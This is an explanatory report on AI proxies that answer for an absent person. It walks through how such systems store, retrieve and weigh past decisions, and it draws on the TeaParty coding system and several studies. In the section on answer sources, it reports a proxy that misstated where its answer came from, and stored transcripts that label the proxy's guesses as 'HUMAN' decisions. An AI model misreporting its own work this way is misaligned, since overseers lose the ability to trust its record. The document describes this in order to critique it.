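# AI Proxies That Answer on a Person's Behalf

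## What an AI proxy is and what it is asked to do

An AI proxy is a language model that answers questions on behalf of one real person. Its task is to give the answer that person would give now, based on a record of what they have said and decided. Many proxies also imitate the person's writing style and attach a confidence score. A proxy lets whoever asked the question get a reply and act on it when the person is on a plane, in another meeting or too ill to speak.

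Such systems go by several names. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias et al., 2026) defines a cognitive digital twin as a representation of a specific person's thinking that others can use to predict or simulate that person, or that can act as the person's "communicative or decision-making proxy". The term AI proxy covers only the last of these uses and does not imply that the software has reproduced anyone's mind.

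### An engineering lead and three old decisions

An engineering lead is responsible for a program that a team of coding agents is writing. A coding agent is a language model with tools for planning, editing and running code, and it needs little help from people. While the lead is on a flight, the agents need to make the program convert times between time zones. They can write the conversion themselves or add a dependency, which is an outside library of code that other programmers publish and maintain. A dependency saves work, but the program then relies on strangers' code and inherits its bugs. The agents ask the lead's proxy whether they may add one. The proxy can base its answer on three earlier decisions.

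| When | What the lead decided | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days ago | Refused a date library | "Keep dependencies few" |
| 40 days ago | Approved an encryption library | "Never write our own" |
| 200 days ago | Approved a date library | A deadline |

None of the three decisions settles the question. The recent refusal concerns almost the same subject and is based on a general rule. The encryption approval is about a different subject, but the reason for it might apply here, because time zones are also easy to get wrong. Governments change the rules, sometimes at short notice. The oldest decision was in favour of a library for dates, but the deadline may explain it. Even a colleague who knew the lead well might be unsure.

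This case has every part of a proxy. The lead is the principal, the person on whose behalf the proxy answers. The three stored decisions are the record. The coding agents are the recipient, which means whoever asks the question and acts on the reply, whether a person or software. The recipient sends a question, and the proxy returns an answer and a confidence, which is its estimate of how likely the lead would have been to give the same answer. Because that estimate is about the lead and not about time zones, a proxy can report near-certainty that the lead would refuse the library, and be right, even if refusing is a mistake.

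*Approval Gate and Human Proxy*, part of the documentation for a working system of this kind, describes the steps. The software gathers entries from the record that bear on the question. The model then drafts what the human would say and rates its confidence between 0 and 1. If the rating is at least 0.8, the draft becomes the answer; otherwise, by default, the question goes to the human. An agent that asks a question mid-task gets the reply without stopping, so a wrong answer can affect much of the code before the human sees it.

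The proxy can reply with a question or concern instead of a yes or no. According to *ACT-R Memory Model for the Human Proxy*, which describes the same system's memory (ACT-R is a psychological theory of how people remember), the proxy should ask the questions and raise the concerns that the human would before it approves anything. For example, if a lead always wants to know who maintains a library, the lead's proxy should ask about that too.

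### Language models, context and fine-tuning

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing by repeatedly having it predict the next word and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. As a by-product, the weights come to encode facts, turns of phrase and common opinions. Further training enables the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

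An ordinary model's weights contain nothing about an engineering lead whom nobody has written about. Any information about the lead has to come from the model's context, the text it processes as it writes. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the context to working memory. A proxy's context contains an instruction to answer as the lead would, some entries from the record, and the question. The model writes its reply as a continuation of that text. Its weights don't change, so when the agents ask something in a new session, the software has to supply the record again.

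*How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, an Anthropic tutorial for beginners, puts the context limit for the company's current flagship models at a million tokens (words or fragments of words), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. The lead's three decisions take up a few lines, and a long interview also fits. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and the transcripts averaged around 6,500 words. Decades of email may not fit, in which case the software must select the parts that bear on the question, a step known as retrieval.

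Fine-tuning is the other way to make a model answer as a particular person would. The developer trains the model further on examples of the person's past decisions, which changes its weights, so those decisions influence every reply without appearing in the context. This makes them harder to correct or remove. Anyone with access to the record can find the three-day-old refusal and correct or delete it before the next question, but the weights have no separate entry for it. Fine-tuning also needs many more examples than the three the lead has supplied.

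Developers can use both methods at once, and the fine-tuning examples need not come from the principal. In the current version of their study, Park and colleagues put each participant's interview and survey answers in the context of Claude Opus 5.5. They also fine-tuned a second model on other participants' interviews and answers. This taught the model how interviews relate to survey answers in general, but it still needed a particular person's own material in its context to predict that person's answers.

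When the context doesn't contain an answer, the model generates a plausible one from its weights. In Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here's What Happened Next*, a journalist questions an agent that Park's team had built from a two-hour interview. When the journalist asked whether the family had kept dogs years ago, the agent correctly said that it had, although the interview mentioned only the dogs that relatives have today. When asked for an embarrassing memory, the agent described losing its balance at a college party and falling onto a table of snacks, but nothing like that had happened. Both answers were plausible, and nothing in their wording showed which was true.

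The lead's proxy has the same tendency. With an empty record, it would still give the agents an answer about time zones, probably whatever programmers most often advise. This is the generic answer, the one the model gives when it has no information about the principal. It can match the lead's view by coincidence.

### Assistants, personas and research twins

An assistant and a proxy may use the same record and the same model, but their output goes to different people. An assistant shows its suggestion to the lead, who can discard it, while a proxy sends its answer to someone else, who treats it as the lead's. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between personalised agents, which are "tools customized for you", and personal agents, which replicate your voice and reasoning.

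A proxy is closer to the personal kind, but it does not have to pass for the principal. In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) uses "delegate" for a partial copy of a person that serves one task for a limited time, and calls it a deputy rather than a double. The engineering lead's proxy fits this description because it has to get dependencies right but does not have to convince the lead's friends that it is the lead.

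To build a persona from demographics alone, someone tells the model to answer as, say, a 45-year-old engineering manager in Ohio, and the model produces what it associates with such people. This predicts individuals poorly. When Park and colleagues gave the model only demographic facts, its predictions of survey answers were about as accurate as assigning everyone the most common answer in the sample. A proxy built from too little data about a person risks becoming such a persona without anyone noticing. Bonagiri and colleagues discuss a fictional team lead named Maya and the temptation to substitute a model of "workers like Maya" when there is too little data about her, though her colleagues would still think the model's answers were hers.

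A digital twin in the research sense models a real individual, and may draw on a rich record. But in a study such as Park's, the researchers already have the participant's real answers and use them to score the simulation, and nobody acts on the twin's answers. A proxy is asked a question because the real answer is missing. Good survey scores are relevant evidence about a proxy, but the lead's question about time zones is not a survey item, and no one will check the reply before the agents use it.

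### Why anyone asks a stand-in

When a team of agents must make a decision in the human's absence, it can halt, guess, or act on a stored stand-in for the human's preferences, according to *Human Proxy*, the overview page for the coding system described above. The lead's agents would sit idle until the plane lands if they halt, and someone may have to remove the library tomorrow if they guess. A capable coding agent's guess still has some value, so a proxy has to beat it by enough to justify the work of keeping a record and checking the answers.

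Office workers face a similar problem. Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *From Role to Person*, observe that remote work lets an expert help colleagues without being physically present, but colleagues still cannot draw on the expert's judgment when the expert is unavailable. The paper proposes AI stand-ins called "twin agents".

The uses now in view go well beyond software:

- A coding team's proxy takes part in planning, reviews work and answers the agents' questions while the human is away.
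- In meetings, an AI stand-in can attend for someone who is absent; people who tried the prototype in *I Can't Join, But I Will Send My Agent* (2025) took its contributions as genuine input from the missing colleague.
- For patients who can no longer decide, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends a proposal, not yet built, to fine-tune a model on the patient's own data and have it predict which treatment the patient would choose.
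- In public deliberation, the platform that Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, put online gives each user an agent that interviews them, keeps notes on their views and then joins debates for them.

An absent person's ability to correct their proxy differs in each case. The engineering lead lands in a few hours and can overrule the proxy. Users of Habermolt can edit or withdraw what their agent submitted at any time, but only if they check it. An incapacitated patient may never be able to object or correct the record.

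### Match, confidence and entitlement

Suppose the proxy tells the agents to leave the library out. We can test that answer by asking whether the lead would have said the same, whether the proxy's stated confidence was justified, and whether the proxy should have answered at all. People often treat these as one question of trust, but an answer can pass any one of these tests and fail the other two.

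Match is the simplest of the three. It is judged against what the lead would say now, which may differ from what the lead said 200 days ago. This standard is slightly imprecise because people do not always repeat their own answers, and Brunet treats a person's own consistency as the upper limit on how faithful any copy can be. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) compares several formal definitions of representation for group decisions. The strictest accepts only an exact clone, an agent that behaves as the person would at every step. The paper settles on a looser definition, which requires the participants' expected payoffs over the whole discussion to be the same. In the lead's case, a reply in different words would be acceptable if the agents still produced the code they would have written on the lead's own instructions.

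The proxy's confidence is judged over many answers. If it reports 0.7 on a hundred questions and about seventy of its answers match, its confidence is well calibrated, and the lead can use it to decide which questions are worth an interruption. If it reports 0.95 every time with the same seventy matches, it is no less accurate, but it will send the lead far too few questions. On the time-zone question, the proxy should report lower confidence because three precedents conflict, even if its answer turns out to match.

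Entitlement does not follow from either, and medical ethics already treats it separately. Under the standard of substituted judgment, a surrogate should decide as the patient would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a counterfactual question about what the patient would have chosen and a normative claim that the right decision is the one that matches that choice. A perfect prediction answers only the counterfactual question. For proxies more generally, Bonagiri and colleagues want authority to be a scoped delegation, meaning permission for a stated purpose that is open to inspection and that the principal can revoke. Maya's twin may draft her emails, but it needs separate authorisation to accept a contract, however well it predicts that she would sign.

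Builders and critics disagree on this point. Andersson and Elmqvist hold that a twin agent should never commit actions on the person's behalf. The coding system in *Approval Gate and Human Proxy* lets its proxy approve work, and a project can set a checkpoint so that the proxy's answer stands however low its confidence. According to *Human Proxy*, that proxy's accuracy on real decisions has not been measured. Measuring it would help the lead decide how much to delegate, but the agents would still need information about whether the lead had delegated decisions about libraries at all.

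## Storing and retrieving a person's past decisions

A proxy can use only what somebody has stored, so its answer about time zones depends on what its builders chose to record from each decision and how they chose to retrieve it.

### What to keep from one decision

A useful entry for a past decision contains the situation, the question, the answer, the reason, the date and any later correction. Suppose a team lead rejects a date library. If the record contains only the word "no", the proxy cannot tell which later questions the refusal should apply to. If the lead admits a month later that the refusal was a mistake, the entry should include that correction.

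The reasons matter most when a new question comes up. Without them, the lead's record is just two approvals and one refusal, or one of each among date libraries. The proxy can use the reasons to judge how widely each decision applies. A general rule covers nearly any library, while an approval given under a deadline supports very little once the deadline has passed. If the lead had instead refused the date library because nobody maintained it, the refusal would not count against a well-maintained time zone library.

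TeaParty, the open project behind the coding proxy described earlier, stores many details of each decision. Its *ACT-R Proxy Mapping* lists the fields, including the stage of the work, the project, the outcome, the human's response, the proxy's confidence before and after it read the work under review, and what the proxy got wrong. The software also saves the proxy's predicted answer next to the human's real one, and *Approval Gate and Human Proxy* treats the mismatches as the most valuable material for learning. But there is a field for the human's reason only when the human dismisses one of the proxy's own observations. One file has an entry labelled "reasoning", but it contains the question that the agents asked. The lead's "keep dependencies few" would be saved only if the lead had typed it in the reply.

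A stored memory can record a guess about a person as that person's preference. TeaParty's *Proxy & ACT-R Memory* reproduces an entry from a project to write a joke book, in which the human had remarked, "Don't over think this." The entry adds the implication that when instructions are direct and the task is simple, they should be carried out without elaboration. That is a reasonable guess, but the human gave no reason and may have been in a hurry that day.

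*Hindsight is 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) gives more attention to reasons. Its memory system, Hindsight, uses a language model to turn each conversation into two to five self-contained accounts that keep any explicit justification the model finds. In the paper's example, two friends choose a name for a party playlist. Hindsight stores one passage that covers the names they considered, the playful tone that made Alice favour "Beach Beats", and their decision to use it. A cruder system would store fragments such as "Alice likes Beach Beats".

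### Four ways to use the record

The builder can put the whole record into the model's context. This leaves nothing out and lets the model connect entries that no search would have paired, but the model may overlook the one entry that matters. Latimer and colleagues tested a small open model on LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about chat histories of around 115,000 tokens. The model answered 39.0% correctly with the full history in context and 83.6% with Hindsight selecting the material. Larger models handle long contexts better, so the gap would probably be smaller today.

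A written summary is short enough to load every time the proxy answers, and the principal can read and correct it. Habermolt's agents keep notes of this kind on their users. But a summary loses details. "Prefers few dependencies" describes the lead fairly, but it leaves out the encryption library.

Retrieving past decisions gives the model real cases in the person's own words, but leaves out any case the search misses. Fine-tuning can preserve the person's manner and general tendencies, but nobody can trace a wrong reply to the past decision behind it. TeaParty keeps a record of one person's decisions instead of fine-tuning. It contrasts this with the usual practice of training preferences into a model's weights, which captures the preferences of a whole population of raters.

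In *InterviewSim*, Li, Venkit and colleagues (2026) compared versions of all four methods on real people. They collected published interviews with 1,000 public figures, used the oldest 80% of each person's interviews as the record, and took test questions from the newest 20%. For the main comparison, GPT-4.1 answered 30,355 questions as 100 of these people. Three language models judged how closely its answers matched the real ones and how often they contradicted known facts about the person. A multiple-choice test checked factual knowledge. The scores below are from one of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

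| Material in context | Match with real answer (1–5) | Contradictions | Personality resemblance | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 2.21 | 19.9% | 71.8% | 85.9% |
| Wikipedia profile | 2.17 | 20.1% | 74.0% | 86.0% |
| 100 retrieved answers | 2.61 | 14.9% | 75.6% | 87.7% |
| 1,000 answers in date order | 2.62 | 12.4% | 70.2% | 89.3% |

Given 100 relevant past answers, the model produced replies that matched the person's real ones about as closely as when it was given 1,000 unselected answers. The longer record led to fewer contradictions, presumably because it contained more of the facts, but the replies reflected the person's personality less well. Choosing answers by relevance helped modestly. With a different judge, GPT-4o, replies based on 100 relevant answers scored 3.52 and those based on 100 random ones scored 3.38. Profiles did poorly, but they were Wikipedia biographies,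 which don't describe how someone decides, so the result is only weak evidence against summaries. All of these people were also famous enough for the model to do well from their names alone, so any record would help more with someone unknown, such as an engineering lead.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, for each of the 100 people. The tuned copies resembled the person's personality more closely than the same model given 100 past answers in context (77.8% against 74.8%), but they contradicted known facts more often (16.6% against 13.8%). They conclude that fine-tuning captures how a person communicates but not what they know. This conclusion is slightly too simple, because the tuned copies also did better on the factual multiple-choice test (79.0% against 75.4%). A larger model might retain more facts.

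Builders can combine these methods, and TeaParty uses both a summary and retrieval.

### How TeaParty searches the record

When the agents ask about time zones, the software assembles the proxy's context in five steps:

1. It loads a file of general patterns from earlier sessions. This file goes in whatever the question is.
2. It adds past interactions from a log, choosing those from a similar stage and task.
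3. It turns to a separate database of memories and keeps those that have the right stage of work and the right project.
4. It discards memories whose activation, a measure of how recently and how often the proxy has used them, is too low.
5. It ranks the rest by activation and similarity to the present question, and gives the model the top ten, or about 5,000 tokens.

The third step requires an exact match, so it can remove a useful precedent before ranking. If the lead approved the encryption library on another project, the proxy will not receive that decision here.

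The software measures similarity using embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a model produces from text. Texts with related meanings get similar lists. The usual comparison, cosine similarity, gives 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. TeaParty makes separate embeddings for the situation, the work under review, the question and the human's response, and averages the four similarities. A memory that resembles the present case in several respects therefore ranks above one that resembles it in only one. The developers say this approach is new and has no published validation.

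TeaParty's documentation also describes a session on the joke book in which agents brought six questions to the proxy. The proxy answered the first without consulting the human, after reading the project's files and its memory file, which then had 17 entries. It rejected the agents' statement of what they intended to write because it left out the lessons of an earlier attempt that had gone wrong. The proxy consulted the human before answering the other five questions.

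### Activation and the three precedents

The activation formula comes from ACT-R, the theory of memory mentioned earlier, which John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon University:

B = ln(Σ tᵢ^−d)

B is the activation of one memory. The memory gains a trace each time somebody creates or uses it, and tᵢ is the time since trace i. The decay parameter d is usually 0.5, so a trace contributes one divided by the square root of its age, and its contribution halves whenever its age quadruples. The formula adds these contributions together, so a memory in frequent use stays active even as each trace fades.

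TeaParty's *ACT-R Declarative Memory* gives the formula's empirical basis. In 1991 Anderson and Schooler studied newspaper headlines, speech to children and email archives, and found that the chance of an item becoming relevant again fell as a power of the time since it last appeared. Human forgetting follows a similar curve. It is less certain that one manager's decisions do. TeaParty expects a proxy to have perhaps 50 to 200 interactions in its lifetime, compared with thousands of observations in those archives. It treats the best value of d as an open question.

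Each of the lead's decisions has one trace. With t in days, the refusal has an activation of ln(3^−0.5), or about −0.55. The ranking formula then combines activation with similarity:

score = 0.5 × tanh(B + 0.5) + 0.5 × similarity

Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, which makes the two parts comparable. Another TeaParty page describes a different rescaling, but the code uses tanh. The similarities below are invented for illustration. In this example, the request from 200 days ago happened to mention time zones.

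| Decision | Age in days | Activation | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused a date library | 3 | −0.55 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Approved an encryption library | 40 | −1.84 | 0.40 | −0.24 |
| Approved a date library | 200 | −2.65 | 0.80 | −0.09 |

Ranking by recency alone puts the refusal first and the old approval last, while ranking by similarity alone puts the old approval first. The combined score puts the refusal first, which seems right because it is both recent and on the subject. TeaParty also adds a little random noise to each score, enough that the other two would sometimes swap places.

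The decision about the encryption library ranks last, although its reason may be the one that decides the question. Embeddings mostly capture a text's topic, and the encryption decision is not about time. This does no harm with three memories, because all three fit in the top ten. If there were several hundred, the encryption decision would probably not reach the model, and the proxy would refuse the library without taking "never write our own" into account.

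Hindsight tries to reduce this risk by searching in four ways at once: by meaning, exact keyword, date, and links between memories that share a person, a thing or a cause. It then scores each memory by adding 1/(60 + rank) for every list the memory appears in. A memory that ranks third in two lists scores 0.032, slightly more than the 0.031 for one that ranks first in one list and tenth in another. A link through "dependency" could retrieve the encryption decision, but only if the software had identified dependencies as something worth linking.

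The choice of memory system strongly affects which facts the model sees. In *Beyond Recall*, Gulaya (2026) gave several memory systems identical facts about people and compared the ten facts that each ranked as most relevant to a question. On average, two systems shared 8.3% of their selections, and in 35.9% of comparisons they shared none.

TeaParty's fourth step discards memories with an activation of −0.5 or less, which would remove all three of the lead's decisions if t is measured in days. The developers meant this cut-off to be more lenient than ACT-R's default of 0, but under the formula a memory with a single trace falls below it within three days. To survive at 40 days, a memory would need four traces of that age, and at 200 days it would need nine. The decisions might still reach the model through the log or the patterns file. The documentation says that the cut-off needs calibration,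 and these figures suggest that it needs a large adjustment.

In the real system, t counts interactions, not days. If the agents handle five decisions on Monday and none until Thursday, Monday's memories do not fade in between. The developers argue that nothing has happened to make them less relevant. But the lead may have had relevant experiences elsewhere during those days, such as cleaning up after a faulty library on another project. A separate check on the proxy's confidence uses calendar time.

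A frequently used memory can have a higher activation than a more recent one. Suppose the proxy had also drawn on the encryption decision ten days ago and five days ago. Its three traces would give an activation of about −0.08, higher than that of the refusal. This is how the system distinguishes a habit from a one-off decision. But the formula counts each use by the proxy whether or not the lead agreed with the result, so a misleading memory becomes easier to retrieve each time the proxy uses it.

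### Contradictions and changes of mind

The lead has both approved and refused a date library. TeaParty looks for pairs of decisions like these, with the same stage and project but different outcomes. Simple rules sort the clear cases, and a language model judges the rest. The software then describes the conflict in the proxy's prompt, so that the model does not have to detect it unaided. According to *Human Proxy*, after the session the system removes the outdated memory if the human's preference has changed, and keeps both if the conflict is genuine, so that a later question can go to the human.

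The lead's two decisions show how much this depends on reasons. Without them, the lead seems to have stopped accepting date libraries, so the system would remove the old approval. With the deadline on record, the decisions are consistent, because the lead has a rule against extra dependencies and breaks it under time pressure. If the system deletes the older memory, it loses that exception, and the proxy will answer wrongly at the next deadline. Deletion in TeaParty's database is at least reversible, since it marks a memory as deleted without erasing it.

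The same clean-up is supposed to keep the memory from filling with duplicates. In *ACT-R Memory Model for the Human Proxy*, it can add, update, delete or skip an entry. In the joke-book session it processed 45 candidates, adding 38 and skipping 7, but updated and deleted nothing. The memory more than tripled in that session, and a proxy whose memory grows at that rate will soon depend heavily on its search.

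### How Hindsight revises a belief

TeaParty's developers cite Hindsight for the principle that a contradiction should lower confidence by more than a confirmation raises it. Hindsight divides its memory into four parts: facts about the world, the agent's own experiences, neutral summaries of people and things, and opinions. Each opinion consists of a statement, a confidence between 0 and 1, and the date the agent formed it. For a proxy, the useful part is the separation of evidence from inference. For example, "the lead dislikes libraries" is the software's inference from the fact that the lead refused a date library.

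When a new fact arrives, Hindsight finds related opinions and uses a language model to classify the fact as reinforcing, weakening, contradicting or having no bearing on each one. Reinforcement raises confidence in the opinion by a fixed step, α, while weakening lowers it by α and contradiction lowers it by 2α. Suppose α is 0.1 and the proxy holds the opinion "the lead prefers few dependencies" with a confidence of 0.7. If the lead refuses another dependency, confidence rises to 0.8. If the lead then approves one and the model classifies this as a contradiction, confidence falls to 0.6. Hindsight may also rewrite the opinion. In an example from Latimer and colleagues, some unfavourable evidence changes "Python is the best general-purpose language for data science" to a statement that Python is strong but has trade-offs.

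Biographical background works differently, because new information replaces old. If an agent is described as born in Colorado and a later message gives Texas, its birthplace changes to Texas. This rule is sensible for correcting facts but would be a poor one for preferences, since one hurried exception could erase a settled habit.

*Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026) criticises the use of a single number for confidence because the system cannot reconstruct why the score dropped. A proxy that reports 0.6 for the lead's dislike of dependencies could not point to the approval that lowered the score. The number also measures strength of belief, and nobody has shown that opinions held at 0.6 match the person 60% of the time. Hindsight's benchmark results, up to 91.4% on LongMemEval, do not show whether they do, because the tests mainly measured factual recall and Latimer and colleagues deliberately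 kept opinion formation weak while running them.

TeaParty borrows the principle but counts corrections three times as heavily as approvals, where Hindsight's ratio is two to one. It applies the weighting to a running approval rate that it uses for monitoring. It also has its own justification, which is that approving work the human would have rejected does more harm than asking an unnecessary question.

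### When history should replace a question

A past decision helps only if it is relevant to the present one. In *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding assistants can tell when it is. For example, a user who asks an assistant to "normalize" some data may mean either of two standard calculations. A colleague who has worked with that user before would know which one without asking.

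The benchmark consists of 600 coding sessions with simulated users. Xu and colleagues took short programming tasks that come with automatic tests, and removed or obscured details in a way that was consistent for each user. Each of the 60 combinations of user and ambiguity has ten sessions, with the first five used as history and the other five for evaluation. The assistant may ask questions or submit code, and has eight turns to produce a program that works as the user intended.

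Giving the assistant the user's history raised the share of tasks solved on the first turn by an average of 15.6 percentage points across 12 models, and the share solved eventually by 6.8 points, so the history mostly reduced the number of questions the assistant had to ask. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, going from 24.3% to 60.3% on the first turn. The two models that Xu and colleagues tried on the original tasks, with nothing removed, solved about 90% on the first turn, so even a good model recovers only part of what a user leaves out.

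For three of the models, Xu and colleagues also varied the kind of history. The figures are first-turn successes.

| History | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 15.3% | 18.7% |
| Other users' sessions | 29.0% | 15.7% | 34.7% |
| The user's own sessions | 31.0% | 17.7% | 46.7% |
| Own sessions through mem0 | 11.7% | 9.3% | 18.7% |
| Own sessions through A-mem | 29.3% | 11.7% | 22.7% |
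| Own sessions with a gate | 44.3% | 18.3% | 51.3% |

GPT-5.5 improved almost as much with another user's completed sessions as with the right person's. It probably learned from them what such users tend to leave out, or simply to try an answer before asking. Only GLM-5.2 did much better with the right person's history than with someone else's. Comparing a proxy with a model that has no record can therefore overstate the value of the person's own history, so a fairer comparison is with a model that has someone else's.

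Every model did worse with the two general-purpose memory systems, mem0 and A-mem, than with the raw sessions. Mem0 extracts facts and A-mem writes linked notes. Xu and colleagues suggest that neither looks for how a user's ambiguities were resolved, so that information is lost, just as the reason is lost when only an answer is stored.

The gate is their own method for deciding when to rely on history. Before the assistant replies, a separate model call checks whether the past sessions contain consistent evidence about what this user means. If they do, it points the assistant to the most informative session. If they don't, it lists what remains unclear so the assistant can ask about it. The gate raised first-turn success for all three models and changed eventual success by at most one point. Applied to the lead's record, it should find the evidence inconsistent and list as unclear whether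 time zones are among the things one should never write oneself.

Xu and colleagues deliberately kept the habits of their benchmark's users fixed. Real principals are harder to represent because they can change their minds or make exceptions for deadlines.

### Interpretations and bare facts

If the reasons behind decisions transfer better than the decisions themselves, a builder might try to write down how a person reasons in general. Gulaya tested this with 14 autobiographies, including those of Saint Augustine and Zitkala-Ša, an early twentieth-century Yankton Dakota writer. Software condensed the first half of each book into what Gulaya calls a behavioral specification, a document of about 5,000 words on the author's recurring patterns of judgment. Claude Haiku 4.5 then predicted how the author would respond to situations from the second half. A panel of language models scored each prediction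 against the book, from 1 for a refusal or an irrelevant answer to 5 for predicting the specific outcome.

The model knew little about nine of the authors. For them, the specification alone raised the average score by 0.68 points over no information. This was about three quarters of the 0.91-point gain from the full text of the first half, with a small fraction of the text. Adding the specification to the facts retrieved by four commercial memory systems improved the average for three of them in at least one set-up. It helped most when a question called for interpretation, but could make the reply worse when the retrieved facts already contained the answer.

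The lead's proxy would probably show the same split. A line such as "accepts libraries where mistakes are dangerous" would help the proxy answer questions about time zones, which the record never mentions, but would be a distraction if the agents asked which date library the lead had approved.

There are three reasons to discount the size of the effect. Gulaya also publishes the software that writes the specifications. An autobiography is a single work written in retrospect, so its two halves are more alike than a person's decisions over several years. Some of the benefit also did not depend on using the right person's specification. In a control experiment, the correct specification raised scores by 0.35, and a randomly chosen other author's raised them by 0.15.

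The scoring is a bigger problem for anyone building a proxy, because a refusal earns 1 point and a wrong prediction earns 2, so a model can improve its score by guessing. Scores for the nine little-known authors started at 2.0 or below and rose by an average of 0.89, even with the specification and every extracted fact in context. The typical answer therefore stayed below 3, the score for getting the subject right but the outcome wrong. With the same material, the share of responses that hedged or declined fell from 41.2% to 0.4%. Gulaya presents this drop as an achievement, and it may be one for an assistant, but the lead would rather get the question back when the proxy doesn't know the answer.

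## Producing the answer and putting it in the person's voice

Once the software puts part of the record into the model's context, the model writes a reply. It can repeat a decision the lead has already made, extend that decision to a new case, or fall back on its generic answer.

### Three sources of an answer

Suppose the agents ask the lead's proxy three questions, and it replies in the lead's curt style. (UTC is the world's reference time, and time zones are offsets from it.)

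| The agents ask | The proxy replies | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May we add the date library after all? | "No. Keep dependencies few." | A decision in the record |
| May we add a time zone library? | "No. Keep dependencies few." | An inference from that decision |
| Should we store times in UTC? | "Yes. UTC everywhere." | The model's generic answer |

The answer about the date library repeats a decision from three days ago and will be right unless the lead has since changed their mind. The answer about the time zone library uses the same words, but the lead never said them about time zones. The model applied a general rule to a new case and gave less weight to "never write our own". Nothing in the record concerns how to store times, so the answer about UTC is generic, and only its curt tone comes from the lead.

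The agents can't tell these answers apart because the model produces them all in the same way, with no visible switch from looking things up to guessing. Imitating the lead removes further clues. An ordinary assistant might write "many teams prefer UTC", which shows that the advice is general, but the proxy leaves the phrase out because the lead doesn't talk like that. A single reply can also mix sources, for example by giving an invented reason for a real refusal.

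Asking the proxy to name its source helps only partly, because the proxy can name the wrong one. In TeaParty's joke-book session, the proxy said "I'll respond from memory" before its first answer, but according to *Proxy & ACT-R Memory*, the substance of that answer came from project files it had just read. A stricter rule would require the proxy to quote the entry it relies on, so that software could check that the entry exists and catch invented precedents. A person would still have to judge whether the entry is relevant, for example whether an earlier refusal of a date library settles a question about time zones.

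The proxy was clearer in its final approval in that session. It quoted the human's words, "it looks good", marked them as verbatim, and reported separately which chapters it had read itself. According to *Approval Gate and Human Proxy*, however, TeaParty's stored transcripts label the proxy's words "HUMAN" when it answers on the human's behalf, and the software loads the same file as context for later answers. The proxy's guess in one session can therefore look like a human decision in the next. If a project has set a checkpoint never to consult the human and the proxy returns no text, the software records "Approved."

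### Predicting before and after reading

TeaParty does isolate how one input, the work under review, affects the answer. According to another page of its documentation, *Proxy Sensorium*, the model predicts the human's response twice. The first time, it has only its memories and some facts about the situation, such as the stage of work and the type of task. The second time, it also gets the plan or other work, along with its first prediction and an instruction to revise that prediction. The second prediction becomes the answer. The software treats the difference between the two as a sign of what this human would notice in the work.

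On the time-zone question, the first pass might predict a refusal, because the lead refused a similar library three days ago. The agents' plan then shows that without a library they would have to maintain their own table of every government's clock changes. That makes the case look more like encryption, so the second pass might predict approval.

In the documentation's example, the agents submit a plan that includes moving a database. The model first predicts from memory, with 0.8 confidence, that the human will approve. It then reads the plan, finds no way to undo the move if it fails, and correctly predicts, with 0.85 confidence, that the human will ask for one.

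The current software would miss this reversal. It registers a surprise only when confidence changes by more than 0.3, and here it changes by 0.05. Confidence refers to whichever response the model predicts, so it can stay almost constant while the prediction flips. The implied probability of approval falls from 0.8 to at most 0.15, and a rule that tracked this probability would catch the change. An earlier version checked for a change in the predicted action, but the developers removed that check when they stopped asking the model to label its action in each pass. They are considering restoring the check.

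When the software registers a surprise, it calls the model again to describe the cause in one sentence and two to five short phrases. This description gets its own embedding, so the proxy can later search for times when something similar changed its prediction. It might eventually learn that missing safety measures often matter to the human and formatting never does. This takes a while because, at the expected surprise rate of about 15%, fifty reviews yield only seven or eight examples, and a proxy that already predicts well gets fewer.

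The method can only detect features that affect the model's predictions. If the lead always checks a library's licence but the model ignores licences, both passes will agree and the method will miss the lead's habit. The signal is also noisy, since a model can report different confidence on repeated runs. The second pass may stay too close to the first because its prompt includes the first prediction. Predicting twice also roughly doubles the cost of the model calls.

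The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the lead's record from that of generic advice, because both contribute to the first prediction. Running the proxy again without the record would help. If it still answers "UTC everywhere", the record did not change the answer, and the agents should not treat that answer as evidence of what the lead wants.

### Clones and representatives

Both predictions are about what the lead would say, but a proxy may be good enough as long as its replies result in the same code. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, by Daniel Jarrett and colleagues at Google DeepMind, makes this distinction precise.

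A digital clone matches the person's conditional behaviour, meaning the probability of each possible utterance in each situation. Write π\* for the person's behaviour, π̃ for the model's, x for the situation and u for an utterance. A clone satisfies

π̃(u | x) = π\*(u | x) for every u and x.

Jarrett and colleagues consider this standard too strong in one respect, because it requires the model to match details that have no effect on the outcome. To express this, they suppose that utterances split into a relevant part, u∥, and an irrelevant part, u⊥, much like content and style. A representative then has to match only the probability of the relevant part, which comes from adding up over all the irrelevant variations:

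π(u∥ | x) = ∫ π(u∥, u⊥ | x) du⊥

Suppose the lead would answer the time-zone question with "No, keep it lean" with probability 0.5, "Please don't" with probability 0.2, and "Fine, add it" with probability 0.3. The two refusals add up to 0.7. A model that writes "Permission refused" with probability 0.7 and "Permission granted" with probability 0.3 fails as a clone because it never uses the lead's words, but it exactly matches the relevant part, which is how often the lead gives permission. In practice, the decision is rarely this easy to separate from the wording. For example, "keep it lean" might also prompt the agents to cut other code, which would make the wording relevant too.

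The clone standard is also too weak as a way to evaluate real models, which never match a person perfectly. Small errors in single replies can compound over a conversation. Jarrett and colleagues therefore compare outcomes at the end of the whole process:

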